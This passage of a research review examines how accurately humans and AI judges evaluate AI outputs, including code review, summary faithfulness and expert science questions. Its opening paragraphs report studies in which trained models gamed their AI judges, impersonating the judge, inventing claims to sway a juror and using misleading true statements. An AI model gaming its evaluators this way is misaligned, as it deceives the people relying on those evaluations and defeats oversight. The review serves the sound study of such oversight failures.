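Later experiments mostly replace the human rater with a weaker AI judge, which is cheaper and allows much longer training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, rewarding it when a smaller model judged its answer correct. The model's accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The model had the whole problem and could have kept improving, so missing information can't explain the decline.

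Some of its tricks, such as authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts, resemble those in the earlier study, but others would probably not fool a person. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. The decline was faster when the judge compared two solutions, as on Chatbot Arena. A judge that could not reason at length was also easier to exploit, and it may be the closest parallel to a human rater with three minutes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports the same basic pattern in much smaller models on school mathematics, with AI judges accepting more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell.

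Training can make a model invent more claims without making them harder to detect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them for shifting an AI juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The juror rewarded these claims even though a fixed version of the model, when asked whether they were true, spotted the later inventions more easily than the early ones.

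Studies that compare models before and after training also find that approval and misleading language can rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, up 48%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to mislead) on a set of marketplace tasks.

Large experiments with people measure persuasion rather than the ability to spot errors. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive on political issues, and the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. In a study of 835 Americans, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model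 Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that teaching a small model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive, but further training, based on which arguments had changed people's minds more, added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations). The participants read about matters of opinion, such as whether to keep the penny, so there were no errors for them to miss.

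## Reviewing code

Programmers usually review each other's work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reads before they become part of the shared code. To find a bug, the reviewer has to work out what the code is meant to do, trace what it does, and think of an input for which the two differ.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that checks a function's result and raises an error if the result is wrong. One function takes two lists and should return the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. One assertion for it builds the expected answer by keeping each value in the first list that is also in the second. Although this sounds like the task restated, it keeps both copies if a shared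 value appears twice in the first list, so it raises an error when the function correctly returns just one. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realized it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognized it as correct.

The faulty line shows no visible sign of trouble because it runs, has sensible variable names, and gives the right result for most lists. Before a reviewer sees a program, a compiler and a few tests will usually have caught the mistakes that crash it. In the mistakes that remain, the code does something sensible but different from what was requested. Neat formatting does little to reveal these, since language models write neatly whether or not their logic is right.

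Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for five functions. The programmers compared the assertion with the written description clause by clause, traced its logic, or tried example inputs. They did best when they could match the clauses directly. They decided an assertion was wrong in 29 cases. In 18 of these they had used an input that broke it, but in 14 of the 18 they already suspected the assertion was wrong. A reviewer who finds a line plausible may therefore never look for an input that breaks it. The programmers relied on intuition in 12 of the 50 cases and were wrong in seven.

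### Right-or-wrong verdicts

The main experiment by Kaufman and colleagues comes close to directly testing whether programmers do better than chance. In an online survey that took 45 to 60 minutes, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, judged whether assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 were correct. Each item showed one assertion with a short function and a description of the function's purpose. Half of the assertions were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

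The programmers recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones, a false approval rate of 51%. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 61%, and their chance-corrected score was about 0.23, just above the near-chance threshold of 0.2. With about 720 usable judgments, the margin of error is at least three points either way. The programmers clearly did better than guessing, but their true score could be above or below the threshold.

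Some items came with a comment describing the assertion in plain English, but even accurate comments brought no significant improvement over having none. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked may have lowered accuracy. Programmers were 54.3% accurate with them (a chance-corrected score of 0.09), compared with 62.7% on items with no comment. They were also more confident with these incomplete comments, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. The 54.3% figure comes from only about 140 judgments, which gives a range of roughly 46% to 62%, and the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with accurate comments.

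The programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers were no more accurate. Programmers who caught a wrong assertion had spent somewhat longer on it, an average of 123 seconds compared with 97 for those who accepted one. The researchers chose functions for which the models had produced both a correct assertion and a plausible wrong one, so these items were probably harder than a random sample of the models' work.

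### Searching for security flaws

In ordinary code review, the reviewer has to search the whole change without being told which lines to check, and may be looking for the wrong kind of problem.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 developers to review a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. They planted one of two security flaws in it and did not mention security. One flaw was SQL injection, in which a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker can add their own commands. Textbooks cover it, and 52 of 80 developers (65%) found it. In the other flaw, the program accepted an amount without checking that it wasn't negative. This flaw had the same root cause, a failure to check input, but isn't linked to a famous attack, and only 14 of 66 developers (21%) noticed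 it.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time 13 of the remaining 28 developers found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked amount. 60 developers (41%) never found the flaw in their code. Carelessness alone does not explain this, since 76 of the 146 developers found an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted to check effort. Eight of the developers who never found the unchecked amount said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability.

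The warning came after a first review, so some of the gain might have come from looking twice. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, separated the two effects by giving different people different instructions from the start. They recruited 150 developers, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a 160-line Java change for registering users on a website. The change had two flaws. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break.

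| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

For the two flaws together, a one-sentence instruction to focus on security by itself raised the share found from 12% to 54%. This is a very large effect, with the share a little more than four times as high. The paper describes the instructed developers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

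The checklists made no significant difference, even though both included items that pointed to the planted flaws and the software warned reviewers about any item they left unanswered. More than half of the people with the short checklist still missed the logged password. Evidently, reviewers can know what kind of thing to check and still not recognize it in a particular line. Many of those who missed MD5 said they hadn't known it was unsafe. The only uninstructed reviewer to find the logged password worked at a bank that sent its staff warning emails about this mistake.

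These results fit how developers describe their habits. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners. Only nine named security when asked what they look for in a review, but 111 said they always consider it after the survey questions mentioned it.

Earlier experiments had similar results. According to the 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues, Edmundson and colleagues had people review web applications for security and found that they were not very effective at detecting SQL injection. Naiakshina and colleagues studied writing code instead of reviewing it. They asked 40 computer science students to build a system for storing passwords and told only half of them to make it secure. Twelve students in that half added some protection, and none in the other half did.

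Both experiments by Braz and her colleagues used volunteers recruited online, and most people who opened the study page never finished. The researchers scored only whether each reviewer reported the planted flaw. Reviewers told to look for security problems may also flag more sound code, and these detection rates would not measure this.

### Reviewing patches that AI wrote

People wrote the flaws planted in those studies. The best evidence on expert reviewers of AI-written changes comes from METR (2026), which recruited four maintainers (the programmers who decide what goes into a project) from three well-known open-source projects. They reviewed 296 patches by AI models released between 2024 and late 2025, without knowing who or what had written them. All the patches in the main comparison had passed automated tests.

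METR also mixed in 47 patches that human programmers had written and the projects had merged into their code. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% and estimated that maintainers would still reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Because there were only 47 human patches, the 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

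The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so a rejection doesn't always mean a bug. They rated about 85% of the human-written patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and the AI models had no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would.

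In a smaller part of the study, METR gave maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the automated tests. The maintainers would have accepted a fix for only one of the problems. If the previously merged patches count as correct and the failed ones as wrong, the approval rates are 68% and about 4%, which gives a chance-corrected score of around 0.64. This figure is rough because the two sets were small and had different authors, but it is well above chance. These reviewers knew their projects well, and the human patches in the study changed only about 17 lines on average.

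Reviewers do worse with claims they can't check by reading alone. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes that AI agents had made to speed up software and that projects had accepted. Only 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked. These results show that mistakes get through, but they cover only accepted changes, and the false approval rate also depends on how many useless changes reviewers rejected.

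Two controlled studies tested whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all of the code, but some passages were falsely labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but scanned them no more thoroughly. The study did not score whether participants found the faults planted in the code, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

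In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the fixes, and some switched to it. The code had not changed, so these participants were responding to the supposed author. The study measured preference and had no correct answers to score against.

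At work, many AI-written changes get less attention than they would in an experiment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests that showed signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes.

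Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that, in public projects, the share of accepted AI-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the 14% typical of human work by early 2026. However, in 40% of AI-written pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had asked the AI to write it. Whether AI-written code gets independent review more or less often than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

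### Starting from an AI review

Many programmers now see an AI's review of a change before they write their own. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects them. In the study, 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, did 72 reviews of 12 programs, each between 75 and 528 lines long. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. In a third of the reviews, developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4). In the rest, they got a review that identified every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as an AI's.

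Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised and mostly commented on the places in the code it had pointed to. Those working alone commented on a much wider range of places. Starting from ChatGPT's review led people to report more minor problems but no more serious ones. It also saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code, and even the perfect review saved none.

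In this experiment, developers given an AI review looked less at the rest of the code, but they did not find fewer serious problems than people working alone. With only about 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in that number. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) goes a little further than these main findings when it describes the experiment as showing that an AI review makes people overlook problems elsewhere in the code. GPT-4 was also a much weaker reviewer than current models, and people following a better model's lead would miss fewer problems.

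### AI reviewers on small programs and large changes

AI models now judge small programs very accurately. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), Farrag gave six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, short Python and Java programs, each with a written statement of what it should do. The models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, for a chance-corrected score of about 0.95. When Farrag asked them to explain the problem and fix it, they accepted slightly fewer buggy programs (0.8%) but rejected more correct ones (5.9%).

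Farrag also found that many of the gold labels were wrong. Under the scoring used in an earlier study, the models seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs when asked for explanations and fixes, partly because some of the programs labeled correct were faulty. The earlier study's checking code had never run the tests for one of its three collections. Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had already passed a fresh audit, and a human or AI reviewer who noticed those defects would have been marked wrong.

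Models do far worse on real pull requests. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI code reviewers could find one known defect in each of 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects. The best systems found about a third, and Google's commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. The strongest models tested as reviewers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, were no longer the newest.

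Newer models with better access to the code find more bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a set of 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The AI reviewers could explore the whole project. The best one, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs when only its five most important comments on each pull request were counted. A version using Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Because models are improving this quickly, the one-third figure is best read as a result for the particular models and tools tested.

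The original human reviewers had missed half of these bugs, which people found only after the change was merged. The best AI reviewer found 64.2% of the missed bugs and 79.6% of the ones human reviewers had caught. Yang and colleagues built the set from bugs that people had eventually found, so it can't include any that only an AI would notice, or any that nobody has noticed yet. The results therefore don't show that AI is better than people at code review.

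The amount of code explains much of the gap between small programs and pull requests. In Farrag's study, the model only had to say whether a complete program matched a written statement of its purpose. A pull request may touch many files, and whether a line is wrong can depend on code elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were less effective on larger and more varied changes, and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the project. The reviewers' detection rates were up to 25.5% lower on a company's private code, partly because recognizing its bugs more often required looking beyond the changed lines.

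False alarms also accumulate as a change gets larger. If a model wrongly flags 3.7% of sound functions, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 53% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a change containing 20 sound functions (1 − 0.963²⁰ ≈ 0.53), and a 78% chance on one containing 40. A useful reviewer therefore has to leave out its less certain warnings, including some that point to real bugs.

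The scoring also differs. A model judging whether a small program is correct gets credit for any "no" on a buggy one, but a model reviewing a pull request has to describe the particular bug on record. Reporting a different real bug doesn't count as a detection.

### Which verdicts are near chance

Few of these results can be compared with the 0.2 line, because most reviewers were searching for problems instead of choosing between fixed options. Two results fall below it. Programmers judging assertions with incomplete comments scored 0.09, although the sample was small, and the students in Wen and colleagues' study scored about 0.10 on programs from a model trained to pass simple tests.

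Guessing would rarely find a security flaw. A reviewer who commented on one random line of a 160-line change would hit a given faulty line less than 1% of the time, and would still have to say what was wrong with it, so finding the MD5 flaw 21% of the time is well above chance. Only one reviewer in 33 found the logged password, which is too few to show any ability. But 46% of similar developers who knew to look for security problems found it, so inattention probably explains most of the uninstructed group's failure. Inattention is a weaker explanation for missing the unchecked amount in the 2021 experiment, because 45 of the 52 developers who missed it at first still couldn't find it after the researchers told them the code was vulnerable.

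## Checking summaries of long documents

A rater who checks an AI-written summary has to compare each statement with a source that may run to hundreds of pages. The usual standard is faithfulness, meaning that the source supports everything in the summary. In most datasets, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful.

### The all-claims rule and its cost

Under this rule, small error rates on individual claims add up. If a rater judges each claim correctly 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the rater gets all 20 claims in a summary right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 99% accuracy per claim, this rises to about 82%.

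The effect of a rater's mistakes on the final verdict depends on whether the rater tends to reject supported claims or accept unsupported ones. Suppose a rater wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported ones. This rater approves a fully faithful 20-claim summary only 36% of the time but rejects one with a single false claim 98% of the time, for a balanced accuracy of about 67%. A rater who never rejects a supported claim but misses 40% of false ones approves every faithful summary, but also approves 40% of summaries with one false claim and 6% of those with three.

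The rule covers false or unsupported statements but not omissions. A summary of a contract could leave out the cancellation fee and still be faithful. Checking the summary line by line can't reveal this, so the rater has to know the source well enough to notice the gap. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) notes that lawyers checking summaries of sworn testimony find omissions hard to locate without a comprehensive list of the relevant facts. Its prototype compares the summary with such a list and highlights what is missing, which helps only if the list is complete.

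### Do raters apply the rule?

Many datasets hold a single human verdict on each summary, and researchers assume that raters applied the all-claims rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this assumption in *Averaging Bias*, suspecting that people approve a summary when most of it is right.

The test needed a verdict on every sentence, which the datasets lacked, so Zhang and colleagues had five open language models (three sizes of Qwen3, plus Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) mark each sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. They combined each model's marks by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict rule, since a single 0 makes the whole summary 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported scores 0.67. They then calculated which score correlated more closely with the human verdicts.

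If the models made no mistakes and raters strictly applied the rule, the minimum would match the human verdicts exactly and the mean would match less well. But models do make mistakes, and these hurt the minimum more because one false alarm changes a summary's score from 1 to 0. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a model could be wrong before its mistakes alone might put the mean ahead. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and the other two datasets had no limit. They also judged the sentences of 25 summaries from each dataset by hand. The models disagreed with these judgments on roughly 10% to 29% of sentences, and every model stayed under the limit.

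The researchers then looked for summaries that people had approved even though each of the five models had flagged at least one sentence. They reviewed up to 25 of these per dataset, checking the sentences that all five models had flagged.

| Dataset | Average sentences per summary | Models for which the mean matched better | Approved summaries flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
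|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The mean outperformed the minimum for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but both datasets have flaws that weaken this evidence. HaluEval may not measure human raters at all. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the datasets without human-verified labels and describes its errors as produced by a language model on request. AggreFact-Other contains many texts that aren't summaries, such as answers to questions, and the software that split them into sentences often produced fragments. In the hand-checked sample, 54% of its "sentences" were fragments or otherwise unclear.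 Only 4% of the sampled summaries mixed supported and unsupported sentences, and only mixed summaries can distinguish the minimum from the mean.

On AggreFact-CNN, the differences were all within the margin of error, and on DiverSumm their direction varied by model. Zhang and colleagues reply that a small gap doesn't rule out averaging by the raters. In their simulation, a gap of 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN could appear even if raters had averaged on 60% of the summaries.

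The main weakness is that models, rather than people, judged the individual sentences. The calculated limits depend on a model erring equally often on supported and unsupported sentences, which might not hold if its errors were mostly false alarms. The manual review partly makes up for this, since it confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences across the four datasets. However, the researchers did the review themselves and labeled only the flagged sentences, so they knew which ones the models had rejected.

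Even if the verdicts do follow the mean, raters may not be tolerating errors deliberately. The imaginary rater who overlooks 40% of false claims tries to apply the strict rule but approves many summaries with one error and few with three, so their verdicts would also follow the mean. Developers often rank automatic checkers by how well they agree with human verdicts, so in either case a checker that passes summaries with isolated errors can rank above a stricter, more accurate one.

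### Errors that careful readers miss

Labels collected with much more care also have gaps. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had AI models write three summaries of each of 32 amateur stories from Reddit. The stories average under 800 words, but the summaries are hard to check because much of a story is implied, and a summary can get the plot wrong without contradicting any particular sentence. One summary describes a narrator who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, but the end of the story makes clear that the narrator has lured a woman over to kill her and eat her heart.

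The researchers compared three ways of checking. Freelancers from Upwork judged every sentence and explained any rejection, and a summary failed if two of the three freelancers rejected the same sentence. Three of the researchers, acting as experts, judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. In a hybrid method, GPT-4 listed possible errors and three new freelancers read the list before giving a verdict. The researchers then pooled the errors, removed those the hybrid method had flagged by mistake, and concluded that 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful.

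| Method | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Found by no other method | Faithful summaries wrongly rejected (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Experts | 43 | 4 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's list | 50 | 6 | 15 |

The false-alarm rates for the freelancers and the experts had to be zero, because the pooled labels count every error either group reported as genuine. The labels also leave out any error that all three methods missed.

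The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence agreed closely, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. But they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The experts found more of the unfaithful ones, even though all three had initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries. Many of the missed errors were small, such as the wrong character throwing something out of a car window, but obvious once pointed out.

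Summaries of whole books are hard to check because reading the source takes so long. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiring 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. The 26 books, which averaged about 121,000 tokens, were works of fiction published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-4 split 130 AI-written summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers, who could search the full text, marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and added a quotation where they could find one. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours.

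Readers marked every claim as faithful in only five of the 130 summaries. They accepted about 90% of the claims by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, but at that rate a summary with 23 claims would be free of errors only about 9% of the time. About half of the unfaithful claims that the researchers analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, so no single passage would have been enough to refute them.

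Because the readers knew the books, they could also spot omissions. They complained of missing information in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models date from early 2024, and current ones may leave out less. Kim and colleagues measured how faulty the summaries were, but they couldn't measure the readers' accuracy because they had no independent answers to compare with the readers' verdicts.

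Later work has mostly tested AI checkers instead of people. *LongNovel* (2026) covers extracts of up to about 100,000 tokens from Chinese novels, along with English book chapters, and includes both planted errors and errors that models made on their own. Two people checked 204 of its summaries and reached an agreement of 0.902. They saw each unfaithful summary beside a faithful one, which is easier than checking an ordinary summary alone because the differences between the two show where to look.

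### Research reports written by AI

Some AI systems now search the web and write long research reports. Checking one requires comparing it with the wider scientific literature, and a single claim can take hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how well specialists check these reports. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field. Each student wrote the research questions and chose the resulting reports they felt most confident about checking. Students received full payment only if they passed hidden tests.

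The researchers mixed 143 test claims with known answers in among the ordinary ones. They had introduced an error into 120 of the test claims, and the other 23 were well supported. Without AI help, the students judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly, while rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The overall score doesn't establish whether the students were near chance, because their balanced accuracy could be anywhere from about 36%, if they rejected all 23 sound claims, to about 77%, if they accepted them all.

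The students then saw an AI checker's verdict on each claim, with its reasons, and decided whether to change their own verdict. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, higher than the checker's 73%. The checker was right about 40 of the 56 claims the students had misjudged, and the students corrected 32 of those 40. When the checker was wrong about a claim they had judged correctly, they kept the right answer in 19 of 23 cases. After two more rounds with stronger checkers, accuracy reached 90.9%.

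No comparison group rechecked the claims without AI, so part of the gain could have come from rechecking alone. That part is probably small, because in the first round the students corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the checker had got wrong. The planted errors may also differ from the systems' own mistakes, which were common. In the final labels, 27% of the unaltered claims were marked unsupported.

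### Smaller units, quoted evidence and pooled checks

Judging a summary in small pieces makes raters more consistent. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the summaries. They also compared two ways of scoring 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, with three raters for each. Some raters scored the whole summary. Others decided whether the source supported each clause, and the researchers averaged these verdicts. Judging clause by clause reduced the standard deviation between raters, on a 100-point scale, from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles.

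This measures agreement rather than accuracy, and some of the improvement comes simply from averaging. An average of 25 yes-or-no verdicts varies less than a single overall score, even if each verdict is unreliable. Averaging also gives partial credit, which the all-claims rule doesn't allow. Krishna and colleagues found that judging a random half of the clauses gave similar scores for much less work. This is reasonable for comparing systems, but a person who checks half of a summary will miss a lone error at least half the time.

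To test accuracy directly, the same researchers altered 50 clauses in human-written summaries, for example by swapping a name or adding "not", and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters classified 93% correctly, a chance-corrected score of 0.86. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source did not help. Raters scored 92% whether software or a person had chosen the highlights, and most of those questioned afterwards said that the highlights could not replace reading the whole document. Even with changes this simple, a rater with 93% accuracy per clause would classify 20 in a row correctly only about 23% of the time.

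Highlighting only the evidence that supports a sentence in an AI's response can mislead people checking it. In a study of 30 people, *eTracer* (2026) compared this with highlighting the contradicting evidence too. On sentences where the source evidence conflicted, accuracy was 23.4% with supporting evidence alone and 51.9% with both kinds. The highlights came from human annotations, so they were better than an automatic system would produce. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people checking AI answers against a document worked faster with either retrieved passages or an AI's explanation, but the explanation made them worse at detecting wrong answers.

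Many projects require raters to quote evidence. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators who called a sentence unfaithful had to cite the source and explain their reasoning. The researchers also used AI models to find possible mistakes, and annotators rechecked a label whenever any model's answer differed from it. Requiring quotations makes raters return to the text and makes their verdicts easy for others to check. It works less well for claims about a book's themes or style, or for invented details that no passage mentions. The readers hired by Kim and colleagues could cite nothing for or against 107 of the claims. None of these projects compared raters who had to quote evidence with raters who didn't, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

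Results from Subbiah and colleagues show that pooling several methods finds more errors, but it also combines their false alarms. Freelancers who saw GPT-4's list wrongly rejected 15 of 36 faithful summaries. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in summaries of short descriptions, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found no error in slightly over half. Pooled checks therefore need a final review against the source, although confirming a suspected error takes much less effort than finding it.

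### Missed errors or near-chance accuracy?

One group of raters does fall below the near-chance line. Before their main study, Subbiah and colleagues had four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judge each summary as a whole. A panel approved a summary if at least three of its four workers did, and the panels approved 97% of the summaries. Since 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful, the panels could have caught at most about three of them. Their balanced accuracy was at most about 52.5%, a chance-corrected score of 0.05.

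Panels of Upwork freelancers approved only 64% of the same summaries when asked the same question, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the Mechanical Turk workers' result. Those workers may have barely read the stories, and Subbiah and colleagues advise against using the site for this kind of work.

In these studies, people who read the source carefully miss many errors in a summary of it and often disagree about whole summaries, but none of the studies shows that their accuracy is near chance. The closest comparable result is from Wen and colleagues' timed reading task, in which raters judged answers rather than summaries. Nobody has tested human raters of whole-book summaries against independently established answers, so their accuracy is unknown.

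## Judging scientific claims and expert answers

A rater can check a summary against its source, but no single document is enough to check whether a chemistry answer is right or a study is sound. The rater needs to know the field, and even specialists know only a small part of it.

### Answering questions outside one's field

Experts did much better than skilled people from other fields on GPQA, a set of 448 science questions that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four options, and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which summarizes the results, highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. People who had a PhD in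 the subject, or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes identified in retrospect.

After correction for guessing, the outsiders scored 0.12 and the experts 0.53. The outsiders were therefore near chance, but still above it. Even with only one answer per question, the 95% interval for their accuracy would be about 30% to 38%, which excludes the 25% expected from guessing. The lay raters in Xu and colleagues' 2026 study scored 38.3% in much less time, so lack of time is probably not the main obstacle.

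Many researchers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. The original validators' scores on this subset are hard to interpret because their own answers determined which questions were included, which raises the experts' scores and lowers the outsiders'. If three people guessed at random on every question, and a question were kept only if at least two of them got it wrong, they would score 25% on the full set but only about 17% on the questions kept, even though nothing had misled them.

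Some of the gold labels are doubtful too. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had new experts review the 198 Diamond questions and marked seven as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question's author. For several of the seven, an original validator had also expressed doubt. The paper added flawed solutions to the other 191, with errors meant to be subtle enough to deceive a non-expert. These solutions can be used to test how well people check an answer, which the original scores don't measure.

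Settling a dispute over one of these labels takes a specialist. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses patterns in AI models' answers to look for mislabelled questions, therefore treats the GPQA labels as correct. It still flagged six of 165 Diamond questions. On flagged questions, weak models typically answer almost at random, while stronger ones converge on the same option labelled wrong. Either an incorrect label or a convincing wrong option could produce this pattern.

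When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%. By September 2026, the leading model had reached 95.45%, according to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, which had stopped testing new models on the benchmark. That is about nine mistakes in 198 questions, not many more than the seven questions with doubtful labels. A person who accepted this model's answers would do far better than the outsiders did with their own research. But the outsiders' 34% accuracy still indicates that an outsider could do little to catch the model's remaining mistakes without help.

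### Recognizing a real finding

Specialists can also struggle with questions in their own field, particularly when they have to predict a result instead of checking the evidence for it. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists altered the findings in 200 abstracts, for example by swapping two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase, and left the background and methods unchanged. Participants saw both versions and had to pick the original.

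The 171 participants, who had an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience, chose correctly 63.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so their chance-corrected score was 0.27. Accuracy was only 66.2% for answers in the top 20% for self-rated expertise. Carelessness probably explains little of the low accuracy, since the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, answers given in under five seconds, and abstracts that a participant recognized. The experts scored only slightly above the near-chance line of 60%, and with 1,011 answers the margin of error is at least three points either way.

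The experts' accuracy rose with their confidence, whereas the programmers who judged AI-written assertions were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

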